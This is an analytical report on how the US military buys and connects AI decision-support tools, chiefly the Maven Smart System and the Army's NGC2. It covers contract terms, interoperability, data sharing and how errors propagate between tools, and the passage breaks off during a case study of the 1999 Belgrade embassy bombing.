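Combining tools from many suppliers depends on open interfaces, which the Pentagon has struggled to get. Proprietary interfaces can stop the government from connecting other software or making updates. GAO reported in January 2025 that several weapons programmes hadn't taken full advantage of open designs, partly because the Pentagon gave them too little incentive. A programme manager pays for openness now, while most of the benefit goes to whoever buys the next tool. In January 2026 the Pentagon ordered its components to keep catalogues of their data and system interfaces.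 These help engineers find interfaces but don't give anyone the right to use those a supplier owns.

The case for one platform is that it works now. Staff learn one system, and a new data feed can reach every authorised user at once. Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* that Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" data analysis systems. Maven is also spreading from intelligence to logistics, force readiness and budget data, according to Edwards (2026) in *Cameron Stanley*. Samuelson argued that little else on the market can do what Maven's data model does. If so, insisting on several suppliers today would give operators worse tools. But Samuelson's command was an early adopter of Maven and has a stake in it. Rivals also have less reason to catch up when the largest customer has already chosen Maven.

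Officials from several organisations told GAO that they feared supplier lock-in, because the Chief Digital and AI Office was relying on one contractor's AI software in its experiments. Another risk of a single platform is that an error in its data model or an outage would affect everyone who uses it, whereas the failure of a crew-scheduling tool mostly affects crew scheduling.

A platform with tools from other companies is meant to offer both sets of benefits. In May 2024 the Chief Digital and AI Office announced such a plan, called Open Data and Applications Government-owned Interoperable Repositories (Open DAGIR). It combines shared infrastructure that can take in new tools quickly, applications the government licenses from companies, and a buying process for testing new products and expanding the successful ones. Officials told GAO that there would still be no single data store or integration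 layer for the whole Pentagon.

The Army has moved toward this model in NGC2. It began with prototypes from competing teams and remained open to more, DefenseScoop reported. In the U.S. Army's *Army announces additional competitive award for Next Generation Command and Control*, a general described the approach as a way to "drive continuous competition". After months of testing involving two large defence companies, the Army chose Anduril in June 2026 to lead the common data layer, through which applications and AI models get their data, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The layer joins Anduril's Lattice software to Palantir's Foundry, while Raft supplies the registries of data and services, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026).

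It made sense for the Army to compare working systems, with soldiers taking part, before it settled on a data layer, because that layer is the part that costs most to change later. But the total cost is still uncertain. In August 2026, GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) called for better schedule and cost information as the Army expands the network.

The weakness of this model is that the company running the platform may also sell tools that compete with those of other suppliers. It could give its own products better access to data or charge other suppliers to connect. The model therefore works best when the armed force owns the interfaces and decides who may connect.

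A platform with outside suppliers looks like the best choice for tools that will last many years, provided that the government keeps this control. But a single platform has better evidence from real operations, and a command at war can reasonably prefer it. Separate tools make sense mainly where somebody has the money and authority to connect them, which the Air Force's list suggests is uncommon.

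### Contract terms that keep a choice open

How free a buyer will be later depends on the details of the contract, and the name of the buying model shows little about them. Descriptions of Maven, for example, conflict. A Marine Corps message quoted in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) calls it a government-owned platform that a contractor operates, with data and interfaces that belong to the Pentagon. Stanley has called it Palantir's "software-as-a-service product", which normally means that customers rent software the supplier owns. Both could be partly right if the Pentagon owns the data and connections while Palantir owns the program.

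Data rights should cover the original reports and images, and also the data that staff create while using a tool, such as corrections, tags, saved searches and records of past decisions. When analysts correct an image classifier thousands of times, for example, their corrections become valuable training data for a replacement. If the supplier keeps this data, or returns it in a format that only its own software can read, a competitor has to start almost from nothing.

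An armed force that owns the interfaces between its tools can attach a new one without asking the current supplier. Owning the data model, which defines the data the tools exchange, matters as much, because without it the force will have to translate all its data when it changes supplier.

Contracts need separate terms for model updates, because a supplier that hosts a language model can change how a tool behaves without anyone at the headquarters installing anything. These terms should state how much warning the supplier gives, how long the old version stays available and who pays for new tests. The Pentagon's 30-day rule for new models makes them more important.

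Usage limits restrict who may use the software, where, or for what purpose. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that until October 2026, the Marine Corps' licence for Maven covered only certain commands and organisations, and only on one secret-level network. About 5,500 Marines used Maven in the month before an August training summit. The new licence covers every command, including the reserves, on any network they have permission to use. Limits on what the software may be used for can cause sharper conflict, as in the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with the AI company Anthropic.

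A buyer can get all these terms at the lowest price before signing, while other companies are still competing for the contract. Once thousands of people depend on the software every day, the supplier has much less reason to make concessions.

### The US move toward one platform

The Pentagon had many people depending on Maven before it gave the system a permanent place in its budget. In May 2024 it signed a five-year contract with Palantir with a ceiling of $480 million, initially for five combatant commands. A year later it raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029 because it expected more demand. Under this type of contract, the government orders what it needs up to the ceiling, so actual spending may be lower.

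The number of users grew even faster than the ceiling. The director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which then ran much of the programme, reported 20,000 active users in May 2025. A senior Pentagon official put the figure at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The official said demand rose once the Iran war began. Users may not have been counted the same way each time, but a difference in counting could not explain growth this large.

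On March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a programme of record by the end of September. Such programmes have a formal place in the Pentagon's long-term budget plans. Congress still votes on the money each year, but commanders can plan on having the system. Feinberg wrote that the change would provide "stable funding", as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

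DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* reports that the order contained almost two dozen instructions. The Chief Digital and AI Office was to take over running Maven from the intelligence agency, and the Pentagon's research and engineering office was to take over security approval. All Maven contracts were to move to an existing Army agreement. These steps address several of the causes of fragmentation by giving one system a single programme office, approving authority and purchasing route.

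Northern Command and Transportation Command told DefenseScoop that they expected no disruption, while most other commands declined to comment or referred questions to the Pentagon. Probasco called the timetable "aggressive" for a programme that had grown so quickly. A former senior defence official suspected that the rush had left security flaws, but offered no specific evidence.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Harper repeated the goal eight days beforehand but didn't report how far officials had got. The new Marine Corps licence took effect on October 1, the first day of the next fiscal year. That timing would fit a completed move to new contracts, but Vincent and Terrill don't connect the two. Feinberg had allowed the research office to change the dates if a step would harm delivery of Maven to its users, so a late transition would not have broken the order. In November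 the Pentagon renamed the Chief Digital and AI Office the Super Intelligence Office, according to a notice carried by Newsroom America.

Armed forces still buy separate systems as Maven spreads. The Coast Guard, which is part of the Department of Homeland Security, included Maven in a plan it published in November. Harper (2026) reports in *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* that the same plan includes Coastal Sentinel, a separate system for linking the service's sensors in one network and producing a shared map. Its first phase is due to begin in San Diego in fiscal year 2027. The Coast Guard will have to decide which system's map crews should trust when the two maps differ.

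### Buying in China and Ukraine

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that China is experimenting with AI decision support at the strategic and tactical levels. They cite *China's Military AI Wish List*, a February 2026 study in which Probasco, Sam Bresnick and Cole McFaul examine the Chinese military's requests for AI tools. Such requests show what Chinese officers think they lack, but they are poor evidence of what the officers received, because a company may never deliver the product or may deliver one that works only on its own. The most sensitive purchases are also unlikely to be made public. The study therefore can't show whether central control has helped China avoid the American problem of tools that don't connect.

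Volunteers and small firms outside Ukraine's defence ministry built a large part of the country's battlefield software, including early versions of Delta, a system that combines reports, drone video and other data on a shared map. The state later adopted Delta. In the title of a 2024 CSIS study, Kateryna Bondar asks whether Ukraine already has working CJADC2 technology.

Ukraine's developers had some advantages that are hard to reproduce through a buying rule. They were close to the soldiers using their software, got immediate feedback from the war, and had fewer old systems to connect. Transportation Command got some of this closeness by moving its engineers onto the operations floor. But volunteer developers can leave or run out of money, and a tool that works for one brigade may not be secure or reliable enough for a whole army. Once a force depends on such a tool, somebody has to pay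 for its upkeep, approve its security and keep it working with the force's other systems.

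## Connecting tools that were built separately

A contract can give an armed force the right to connect two tools, but somebody still has to make the connection work. Suppose a drone films a truck near a bridge at 09:40 and an image recognition tool labels it. At 09:52 a patrol also reports a truck near the bridge. A planner in a headquarters 60 kilometres away is choosing a route for a supply convoy and wants to know how many unknown trucks are near the bridge. The drone's report has to cross a network in a format the planner's software can read. The software must then interpret the report's terms, times and positions as the sender meant them, work out whether the patrol saw the same truck, and check that the planner is allowed to see the report.

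### From the drone to the planner's map

The report first travels by radio, satellite or mobile network. If the link breaks, the planner may not notice, because a map with a missing report looks like a map of an empty road. A display can reveal the gap by showing when each source last sent anything. But a silent source may still be working. In Ukraine, even a faint signal can bring an attack within minutes (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*), so a unit may stop transmitting on purpose.

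When the report arrives, the planner's software has to find each fact in it. US forces have a standard for this, the United States Message Text Format. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, air tasking orders follow this standard and are sent both in older formats and in a newer one based on XML, a common way of labelling data. A translator program copies each field from one format to the matching field in another. If a required field is empty, the program usually rejects the message and shows an operator an error. If the new format has no place for a field, such as the image tool's confidence score, the program may drop it. The entry on the planner's screen then looks complete, and someone would have to compare it with the original to notice the missing field.

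The software now has two reports and must decide whether to show one truck or two. Armed forces call the continuing record of one moving object a track. A simple first test is whether one vehicle could have been in both places:

d ≤ v × t + e₁ + e₂

Here *d* is the distance between the two reported positions, *v* is the highest likely speed, *t* is the time between the reports, and *e₁* and *e₂* are the possible errors in the positions. At 40 kilometres an hour, a truck covers 8 kilometres in the 12 minutes between the reports. If the position the drone reported could be wrong by 50 metres and the patrol's by a kilometre, any two positions within about 9 kilometres of each other pass the test. Dozens of trucks on a busy road could pass, so the software also has to compare their type, direction and markings.

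If the matching rule is too strict, the map shows one truck twice, and the planner may notice two symbols moving together. If the rule is too loose, it merges two trucks into one symbol, which may jump across the map. But if the trucks are parked close together, the planner has no way to spot the merge.

Good matching can also show things that no single record does. US forces began using Palantir's data platform in Afghanistan in 2011. Combining records from different sources on the platform once showed that US forces had raided the same location at least 20 times, according to Lawfare. However, records of a place are easier to match than records of a vehicle, because a place doesn't move between reports.

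Even a correctly matched report can mislead if the sender and receiver use different clocks, maps or definitions. Iran's local time is three and a half hours ahead of Coordinated Universal Time, which military systems commonly use. If a tool mistakes local time for universal time, a sighting looks three and a half hours more recent than it is. The time on a report may also be either when the drone took the picture or when the report arrived. Positions can shift by a hundred metres or more when two maps use different reference models of the Earth, which could put a truck on the wrong side of a river. A maintenance crew may call an aircraft "available" because it can fly, while a planner calls it unavailable because it already has a mission. Users tend to notice impossible results, such as a truck in the middle of a river, but will probably miss a wrong value that looks plausible.

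Finally, the software checks whether the planner may see the report. The US military keeps unclassified, secret and top secret data on separate networks, and Vincent reports that Marines get Maven accounts only on the networks they have permission to use. A planner without access to the drone's report can't tell whether the system is withholding a report or nobody saw a truck. Often the first sign of a withheld report is that two offices give different vehicle counts for the same road. The system could show that it is withholding a report, but sometimes even its existence is secret. Sharing with allies adds further rules.

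### Four ways to make the connection

| Method | Who must agree first | Work for ten systems | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| People retype reports | Nobody | Staff time for every report | Delays, typing errors and outdated copies |
| Common standard | Everyone who uses it | Ten adapters | Suppliers fill in the same field differently |
| Translators between pairs | The owners of each pair | Up to 45 two-way links | An update to one system breaks several links |
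| Platform with one data model | Each system's owner and the platform's owner | Ten connections | An outage or a bad definition affects everyone |

Retyping information from one system into another needs no engineering and works for almost any pair. It suits rare reports and emergencies but fails when hundreds of reports arrive every hour.

With a common standard, each supplier builds one adapter and no company has to own the connection between tools. Standards work well for orders and other messages whose contents rarely change. They are slow to revise because everyone has to adopt the new version. It is also harder to agree on what a word such as "available" means than on where it goes in a message.

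Translators between pairs are often the quickest answer to an urgent need, because only two owners have to cooperate. But the number of possible pairs grows quickly. If each of *n* systems needs a link to every other, the number of two-way links is

n(n − 1) / 2

Linking every pair of ten systems directly takes 10 × 9 / 2, or 45, links. If developers write a separate program for each direction, they have 90 programs to maintain. With a hub, each system needs only one link, for a total of ten. Adding an eleventh system would take up to ten new links without a hub, but only one with it.

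The comparison slightly overstates the hub's advantage, because few headquarters need to link every tool to every other. Ten tools in a simple chain need only nine links, one fewer than with a hub. A hub is most useful when many tools need the same data, as when planners, supply officers and pilots all need to know where the aircraft are.

A hub also makes failures rarer but larger. Suppose each of the 45 direct links is down 1 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is down is 1 − 0.99⁴⁵, or about 36 percent, but nearly all the others will still be working. Now suppose instead that a hub is down 1 percent of the time and its ten connections never fail. For about three and a half days a year, no system can exchange data with any other. The average loss is the same in both cases, but staff can work around one broken link much more easily than they can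 replace all of them at once. An enemy also has good reason to attack the hub.

Everyone who connects to a hub also depends on whoever runs it. According to the Military.com article *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract* (2026), Palantir's supporters argue that its software works with existing systems, so the military can modernise without starting again. But the savings from not starting again also make supplier lock-in harder to escape.

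Most forces will need a mix of methods. Standards suit messages that rarely change, a platform suits data that many people use, and a direct link suits a single urgent connection. Staff should also practise working by hand, because they will have to when the hub fails.

### How Maven grew from image recognition into a platform

The Maven Smart System is the main US example of a platform, but it began with a much narrower job. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Drones were recording more video than analysts could watch, and the project's founding director, Drew Cukor, wanted software that could go through it. CSIS compares this with satellite imagery, citing the chief technology officer of a commercial satellite company, who said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Google was an early partner but withdrew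 in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main industry partner soon afterwards, according to CSIS.

Even with software that recognised objects in video, analysts still had to use many disconnected systems, and some had to compare printouts from terminals in different places. Maven puts these sources on one map. Katrina Manson, a journalist whose book on Maven is a source for CSIS, reported that Central Command's version used 179 data sources in 2024. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. Most of these sources need to send data only to Maven, which takes far fewer links than the nearly 16,000 needed to connect every pair. The platform still needs continual maintenance, because any source can change its format, stop sending data or start using a word differently.

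The U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2025) describes the result as "a live, synchronized view of the battlespace". The feeds behind this view can update at different rates, so a map may show a drone's position from a second ago alongside a day-old report on supply stocks.

The recognition models are separate from the Maven platform, so it can also use models from other suppliers. From 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency produced the models, while the Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the platform's licences and managed its text functions. A model draws a yellow box around a possible object, and a user checks the label in Maven. In March 2026 Palantir described bringing detections from an outside AI system into Maven, where users could ask questions about them in ordinary language. Adding a second model also brings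 back the problem of matching detections, because both models may detect the same truck.

Another layer, Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, connects language models to Maven's data. Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed describe three tools in this layer: one for analysing uploaded documents, one that provides assistants that can use an organisation's own data, and one for building functions around a language model without writing code. Sean Batir, who was Maven's chief technology officer at the intelligence agency, told Manson that language models can also find patterns across thousands of detections and help analysts develop courses of action. Anthropic's Claude was the first model to provide these language abilities, but the Pentagon later ordered its suppliers to remove it.

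Most of what the public knows about this layer comes from Palantir or from people who worked on Maven. A 2023 demonstration that CSIS describes showed an imagined workflow with functions Palantir still planned to build. Uploading documents could also recreate the old problem of outdated copies, because the tool may keep giving answers from last week's plan until somebody uploads the new one.

Without leaving Maven, staff can then select an object on the map, compare the units or aircraft that could respond by time, distance and fuel, send an order and watch the result. For Army artillery, this relies on a direct link to the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS), older software that the Army and Marine Corps use to control their guns. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco explain that Maven gets information about artillery units from AFATDS and sends orders back to it. Maven therefore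 combines two methods, a hub for most data and a direct translator for artillery.

AFATDS still runs, which matters when judging how much Maven has replaced. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, didn't name the "eight or nine systems" whose work Maven now does. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*, from the U.S. Army, gives one likely example, the Command Post Computing Environment, whose tasks Maven is meant to automate. If an older system still supplies data or carries out orders, its faults can affect staff even if they no longer need to open it.

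### What the figures about Maven measure

Several widely quoted figures about Maven come from people who run it, sell it or help to build it.

| Figure | Date | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 active users | May 2025 | Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency |
| About 50,000 users | January 2026 | James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official |
| Roughly 80,000 users | 2026 | CSIS, projecting from Palantir's growth claim |
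| More than 100,000 users | September 2026 | Mazol |
| More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours | Start of the Iran war | CSIS, without naming a source |
| 13,000 targets in 38 days | Iran war | Cameron Stanley |
| Targeting five times faster with language models | Published 2026 | An anonymous official, in Manson's book |

The reported user numbers are consistent with each other. Palantir says the number of users has doubled every six months for more than two years. Starting from 20,000 in May 2025, that rate gives about 50,000 in January 2026, as Mazol said, and 100,000 in July. Mazol linked the later growth to the Iran war, but Maven would have passed 100,000 users before September at its earlier rate. The war may have changed who wanted an account or how heavily people used Maven, but these figures don't measure that.

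The strike figures are harder to interpret. Harper reports that Stanley told a conference Maven had helped the US military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. That is about 340 a day, roughly a third of the figure for the first 24 hours. A force can prepare its first targets months ahead, so the first day's figure reflects earlier planning as well as the speed of the software. Aircraft, weapons and crews also limit how many targets a force can strike. Neither figure shows how many strikes would have happened without Maven.

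The fivefold gain is even weaker evidence. The anonymous official said it came on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Together, the two gains would make targeting 50 times faster, but CSIS doesn't explain which steps the official meant or how they were timed. As with the air tasking cycle, a large gain in one step may speed up the whole process by much less.

The Pentagon relies on Maven as a shared interface for CJADC2 (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director*, 2026). When so many people use the same data, someone needs the authority to decide what the data mean. Yet in November 2026 Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who was directing Maven (Vincent, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, 2026). An anonymous source said that the director, Colonel Molly Solsbury, had left the post.

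The Pentagon may have a successor it prefers not to name, but a unit that finds two tools using "available" in different ways still needs to know whom to ask. The Marine Corps addressed part of this problem in October, when it told its commands to appoint people to lead their use of Maven and to find their counterparts in the headquarters above and below them.

### The Army's layered alternative

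The Army began Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) with a plan for the whole system, divided into four layers, whereas Maven grew outward from one tool. Major General Patrick Ellis, who led the main prototype as commander of the 4th Infantry Division, describes the layers in AFCEA's *The U.S. Army’s Next Generation Command and Control Is ‘Ready,’ Leader Says*. The transport layer, at the bottom, contains the radios and other links. The infrastructure layer above it brings the different data feeds together on the Army's computers. The data layer cleans, labels and synchronises the data, according to the U.S. Army's *NGC2*. Soldiers do most of their work in the application layer at the top.

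This design puts much of the work of translating formats and agreeing on definitions into one layer. Ellis wanted soldiers to spend their time in the applications without having to "fight the data layer". Each older system handled one function, such as artillery, logistics or airspace, and officers had to combine the results themselves.

The Army wants a common data layer but will let units have different applications, computers and radios, according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). The two prototype divisions will test that idea. Anduril led the complete system for the 4th Infantry Division, and Lockheed Martin led a rival one for the 25th. The U.S. Army announced that it picked Anduril's team for the common data layer in June 2026 and kept Lockheed Martin in charge of the rest of the 25th's system. Lockheed Martin therefore has to make its system work with a competitor's data layer.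 The Army planned to synchronise the two divisions by the end of the year, according to Williams's *Army aims to sync two divisions using next-gen C2 by year’s end* (2026).

The largest trial so far took place in July at Fort Irwin, in the Californian desert, with about 8,900 people. Ellis said the division took less than four minutes to process each target and that the volume of fire rose by 60 percent. Ellis credited both better use of data and the way the division headquarters supported its brigades, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the software. The number of applications had grown from eight at the previous event to the thirties or forties. This suggests that companies can add tools to a shared layer quickly, but it doesn't show how well the tools work together.

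The trial also showed how much depends on the other layers. *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that some hardware performed so badly in the heat that soldiers cooled it with T-shirts soaked in ice water. Soldiers were also using new drones that were not connected to NGC2 at the time, so the data layer couldn't share what those drones saw. Some applications were on the secret network and others on an unclassified one, so the common layer had not removed the permission problem. Ellis called the system "functional but not optimized".

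The Army is expanding NGC2 in stages. III Armored Corps in Texas is getting only the transport and infrastructure layers at first, to replace a network the Army began fielding in 2004. Its soldiers will have better links and computers before the shared data layer. I Corps, which covers the Pacific, is due to get all four layers, starting with software this autumn. Its units may be thousands of miles apart with unreliable links, so they may have to work from separate copies of the data for hours and reconcile them later, which the Army can't fully test in a single desert training area.

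Nine more companies are supplying new applications under contracts worth $93.6 million in their first year (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*). The speed of the wider rollout depends on the resources available, according to the head of the formation responsible for fielding the system (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*).

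NGC2's layers should make it easier to replace one application or radio, but the other elements still depend on its data layer. Anduril leads that layer, although it has said that no single company should control every element of the Army's command system. NGC2 is also not fully independent of Maven, because its data layer includes Palantir's Foundry. A flaw in software that both systems share could affect both at once.

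The Army will also have to connect Maven and NGC2. *Army leaders discuss operationalizing NGC2* (Walker, 2026) reports that the 4th Infantry Division used an application called the Artillery Execution Suite as part of NGC2 in a February exercise. Maven's established artillery link is to AFATDS. The ammunition tool that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose would have to work with Maven, NGC2 and the Army's supply records. Even when linked, the two systems may match reports or define terms differently, so staff could see different versions of what should be a shared picture of the battle.

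Maven has the stronger record for now because forces have used it in a war, while NGC2 has mostly been in trials. NGC2 looks like the better long-term design if the Army can keep control of the data layer and make it work over poor connections.

### Why a force's own data are hard to get

Armed forces often know more about where their units are than about what those units can do. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that US forces now share intelligence and the positions of friendly units almost in real time, but have made much less progress in sharing data on ammunition stocks, truck drivers, spare parts and pilots' qualifications. This is why *Beyond Targeting* treats data as a bigger obstacle than software.

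Maven already handles target lists for Army artillery, and parcel companies already use the kind of scheduling program that resupply and air planning need. The Army would have to adapt the scheduling programs for bad roads and enemy attacks, but it wouldn't have to invent a new kind of software.

The data are harder because they belong to many small units. Besides pilots' qualifications, an air scheduler needs to know which weapons each aircraft can carry and how much fuel and ammunition each base has. Units often treat such records as local administration, but planners elsewhere may need them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recall last-minute questions such as whether any external fuel tanks were available to extend an aircraft's range, or which missiles a ship could still fire after half its launch cells failed. Somebody in the force knows the answer, but a scheduling program can't use it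 until it is in a shared system.

Data owners may keep their data to themselves because they worry, understandably, that others will misread it, find mistakes in it or overlook its limits. For example, a squadron may know that one column in its spreadsheet is a month out of date, but other users may not. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think owners should help decide how the platform uses their data instead of refusing access. Involving owners would also be a good way to find out whether two squadrons use the same word differently.

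Orders from senior leaders haven't solved the problem. Twenty years ago, the Pentagon's main defence review called for common data definitions and standards. A 2021 memo and the January 2026 order for data catalogues again pressed for data sharing. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe the remaining barriers as mainly bureaucratic and think top-level support has never been stronger.

Bureaucracy is probably only part of the reason units are reluctant to share data. A vehicle with a tracking device can report its position automatically, but somebody has to count shells and record a pilot's new qualification. The squadron does that work, while much of the benefit goes to a headquarters it may never deal with. Putting the data in a shared system also creates a security risk, because an enemy who got in could learn which units had shortages.

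Access doesn't make the data accurate either. Higher headquarters already receive the Army's ammunition reports, which still have a reputation for gaps and mistakes. Connecting Maven to those reports would spread the same mistakes faster. One remedy is to record data in a usable form from the start. According to DefenseScoop, the Marine Corps now requires units to send situation reports through an application that will run inside Maven. This should remove a round of retyping, if Marines in the field find the application quick enough to fill in properly.

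Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco base their conclusion on two proposed systems, so they can't compare the actual costs of the data and the software. But other evidence supports their conclusion. The Air Force already has several planning tools that apparently lack live data. Harper reports that Stanley, who has every reason to praise Maven, said in September 2026 that the Pentagon was "really good" at tactical uses but not at connecting its logistics and supply chains.

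Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recommend that the Pentagon have units make their reports digital, put them into standard formats, store them where others can reach them, and turn them into feeds that update continuously. The last step is the easiest to neglect, because a single upload is enough for a convincing demonstration. A buyer can check for it by changing one real record at the squadron, such as a pilot's qualification, and timing how long the scheduler takes to use the new information. The connection isn't finished if the update still depends on someone phoning the squadron's clerk.

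## How an error at one step affects the later steps

A working connection delivers a wrong record to the planner as quickly as a correct one. Later steps may then catch the error, pass it on or make it worse.

Suppose a chain has four steps: recognising objects, merging reports, proposing a plan and drafting the order. Each step is right 95 percent of the time. The errors are independent, so a mistake at one step makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all four steps are right is

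0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

If each step is correct 95 percent of the time and errors are independent, a chain of ten steps gets every step right in about 60 percent of runs. A buyer could choose four tools that each meet a 95 percent requirement and still get a chain that makes an error in nearly one run out of five.

Real errors are seldom independent. Fog, for instance, can spoil a drone's pictures and also keep a patrol from seeing anything, which leaves the tool that merges their reports with little to work on. If four steps are each right 95 percent of the time, the whole chain is right 95 percent of the time when they always fail in the same runs, but only 80 percent when no two ever fail together. Errors therefore do a chain less harm when they coincide. But when two tools are supposed to check each other, coinciding errors do the most harm, because neither tool can reveal the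 other's mistake.

### When later steps correct an error and when they magnify it

A later step can correct an error if it has information that the earlier step lacked, and if somebody has the time and authority to send the work back. A supply officer who reads that a battery holds 4,000 shells may know that its trucks can't carry that many, and question the figure. If people at each of the four steps caught half of that step's errors before passing the work on, the chance of a fully correct run would rise from 81 to about 90 percent.

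A program that searches for the best option can magnify an earlier error. Suppose ten depots each hold 400 shells, but a clerk has typed 4,000 for one of them. A program looking for the depot with the most to spare will choose the wrong record every time. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse, because the option that looks best is more likely than the others to have a score inflated by a mistake. A tool that compares thousands of plans is more prone to this than a staff that compares three, because there are more chances for an error to make a bad plan look best.

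Cutoffs also magnify small errors. If an image tool passes on only the objects with a confidence score above 0.8, the planner's map shows a truck that scored 0.81 but an empty road where another truck scored 0.79, although the two scores are almost the same.

### Two tools that agree

Staff trust a report more when another tool confirms it. How much more they should trust it depends on how rare the thing it reports is and whether the tools make the same mistakes.

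Take a detector that looks for one type of military truck. It finds 90 percent of these trucks and wrongly flags 5 percent of other vehicles. Of 10,000 vehicles in the area, 100 are of the right type. The detector flags 90 of them, along with 495 of the other 9,900, so only 90 of its 585 flags are right, or about 15 percent. In general, if a fraction *p* of the cases are true, and the tool flags a fraction *h* of true cases and *f* of false ones, the share of flags that are right is

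ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)

The force now buys another detector with the same two rates and acts only when both tools flag a vehicle.

| Tools used | Correct flags | False flags | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Two, with independent errors | 81 | about 25 | 77% |
| Two, with one in five false flags always shared | 81 | about 119 | 41% |
| Two, with identical errors | 90 | 495 | 15% |

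A second tool whose errors are independent of the first's removes 19 out of every 20 false flags, but the pair misses 19 real trucks where the single detector missed 10. A second tool that repeats every error removes no false flags. The middle case is probably the most realistic, and in it even a small share of common errors removes much of the benefit. In all three cases with two tools, the planner's screen shows only that the tools agree.

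By the same formula, a tool can do well in a demonstration and badly in the field. If half the vehicles in a supplier's test pictures are of the right type, about 95 percent of this detector's flags will be correct. If a unit takes the same detector to a region where only one vehicle in a hundred is of that type, most of its flags will be false.

### How separately bought tools come to share errors

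Two companies can sell different products trained on the same public collection of images or built on the same base model, which is a general model that developers train further for particular jobs. The companies may also have hired the same contractor to label their training images. If that contractor confused fuel trucks with missile carriers, both products will tend to make the same mistake. Unless the purchase contract requires a list of models and data sources, nobody has to tell the buyer about these overlaps, and a later update can introduce new ones.

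Tools that are built differently can still depend on the same inputs, such as one satellite picture, one elevation map or one database of buildings. Bad conditions can also affect every tool that relies on cameras. Pentagon data from 2024, cited by Air Force Times, put Maven's accuracy in identifying objects at roughly 60 percent, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, but below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. Newer models may do much better, but when bad conditions cause one camera-based tool to make errors, another is likely to repeat them.

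Tools developed separately can still make the same errors. In a 1986 experiment, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of the same program, for a simplified missile-defence problem, and ran each version on a million test cases. Most versions rarely failed, but several failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Some cases are harder than others, so different people make mistakes on the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, 2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models from the same provider had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different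 providers.

Buying tools from several suppliers therefore makes independent errors more likely but does not guarantee them. An armed force can test for independence directly by running both tools on the same cases with known answers and counting how often both are wrong on the same case.

### How connections add errors of their own

Two accurate tools can produce a wrong result if information is lost or misinterpreted between them. If an interface drops a confidence score, the next tool cannot distinguish a guess from a near-certainty. Even when the score is passed on, the next tool may misinterpret it. Many NATO forces grade a report's credibility from 1 to 6, where 1 means other sources confirm it and 5 means it is improbable. Software that assumes higher numbers are better would rank the improbable report above the confirmed one. Scores from different suppliers are also hard to compare,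 since one company's 0.9 may mean the tool is right nine times out of ten, while another's may only mean the picture resembles the training examples.

Records go out of date without anyone making a new mistake. If 2 percent of the buildings on a list change their use each year and nobody updates the list, about 18 percent of the entries will be wrong after ten years. Labels can fail in a similar way when databases group buildings differently. One database may use "naval base" for everything inside an outer wall, while another has a separate entry for each building. A program that copies the site's label to each building will then label a clinic or school inside the wall as a naval base.

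A tool's output can also be mistaken for new evidence. Suppose the truck detector flags a vehicle, a summary tool includes the flag in its morning report, and an analyst repeats it in a message to another headquarters. A merging tool there may count the detector, the report and the message as three sources. Intelligence officers call this circular reporting. If the tool treats even one repetition as independent confirmation, it will raise its estimate that the flag is correct from 15 to 77 percent, although nobody has looked at the vehicle again. To prevent this, a record of each statement's origin has to stay attached to it through every summary and translation. Language models make copies harder to recognise because they reword what they summarise.

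### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Most of the failures described above occurred in the force's chain of offices and databases, although the force had no modern AI. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, explained the failures to a committee of the US House of Representatives in the *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999).

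The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military supply agency. The CIA had its street address but no coordinates, and none of the three maps it consulted showed the building. An intelligence officer estimated its position with methods that the US military teaches for land navigation, which give only an approximate location. The estimated position was that of the embassy, about 300 metres from the headquarters.

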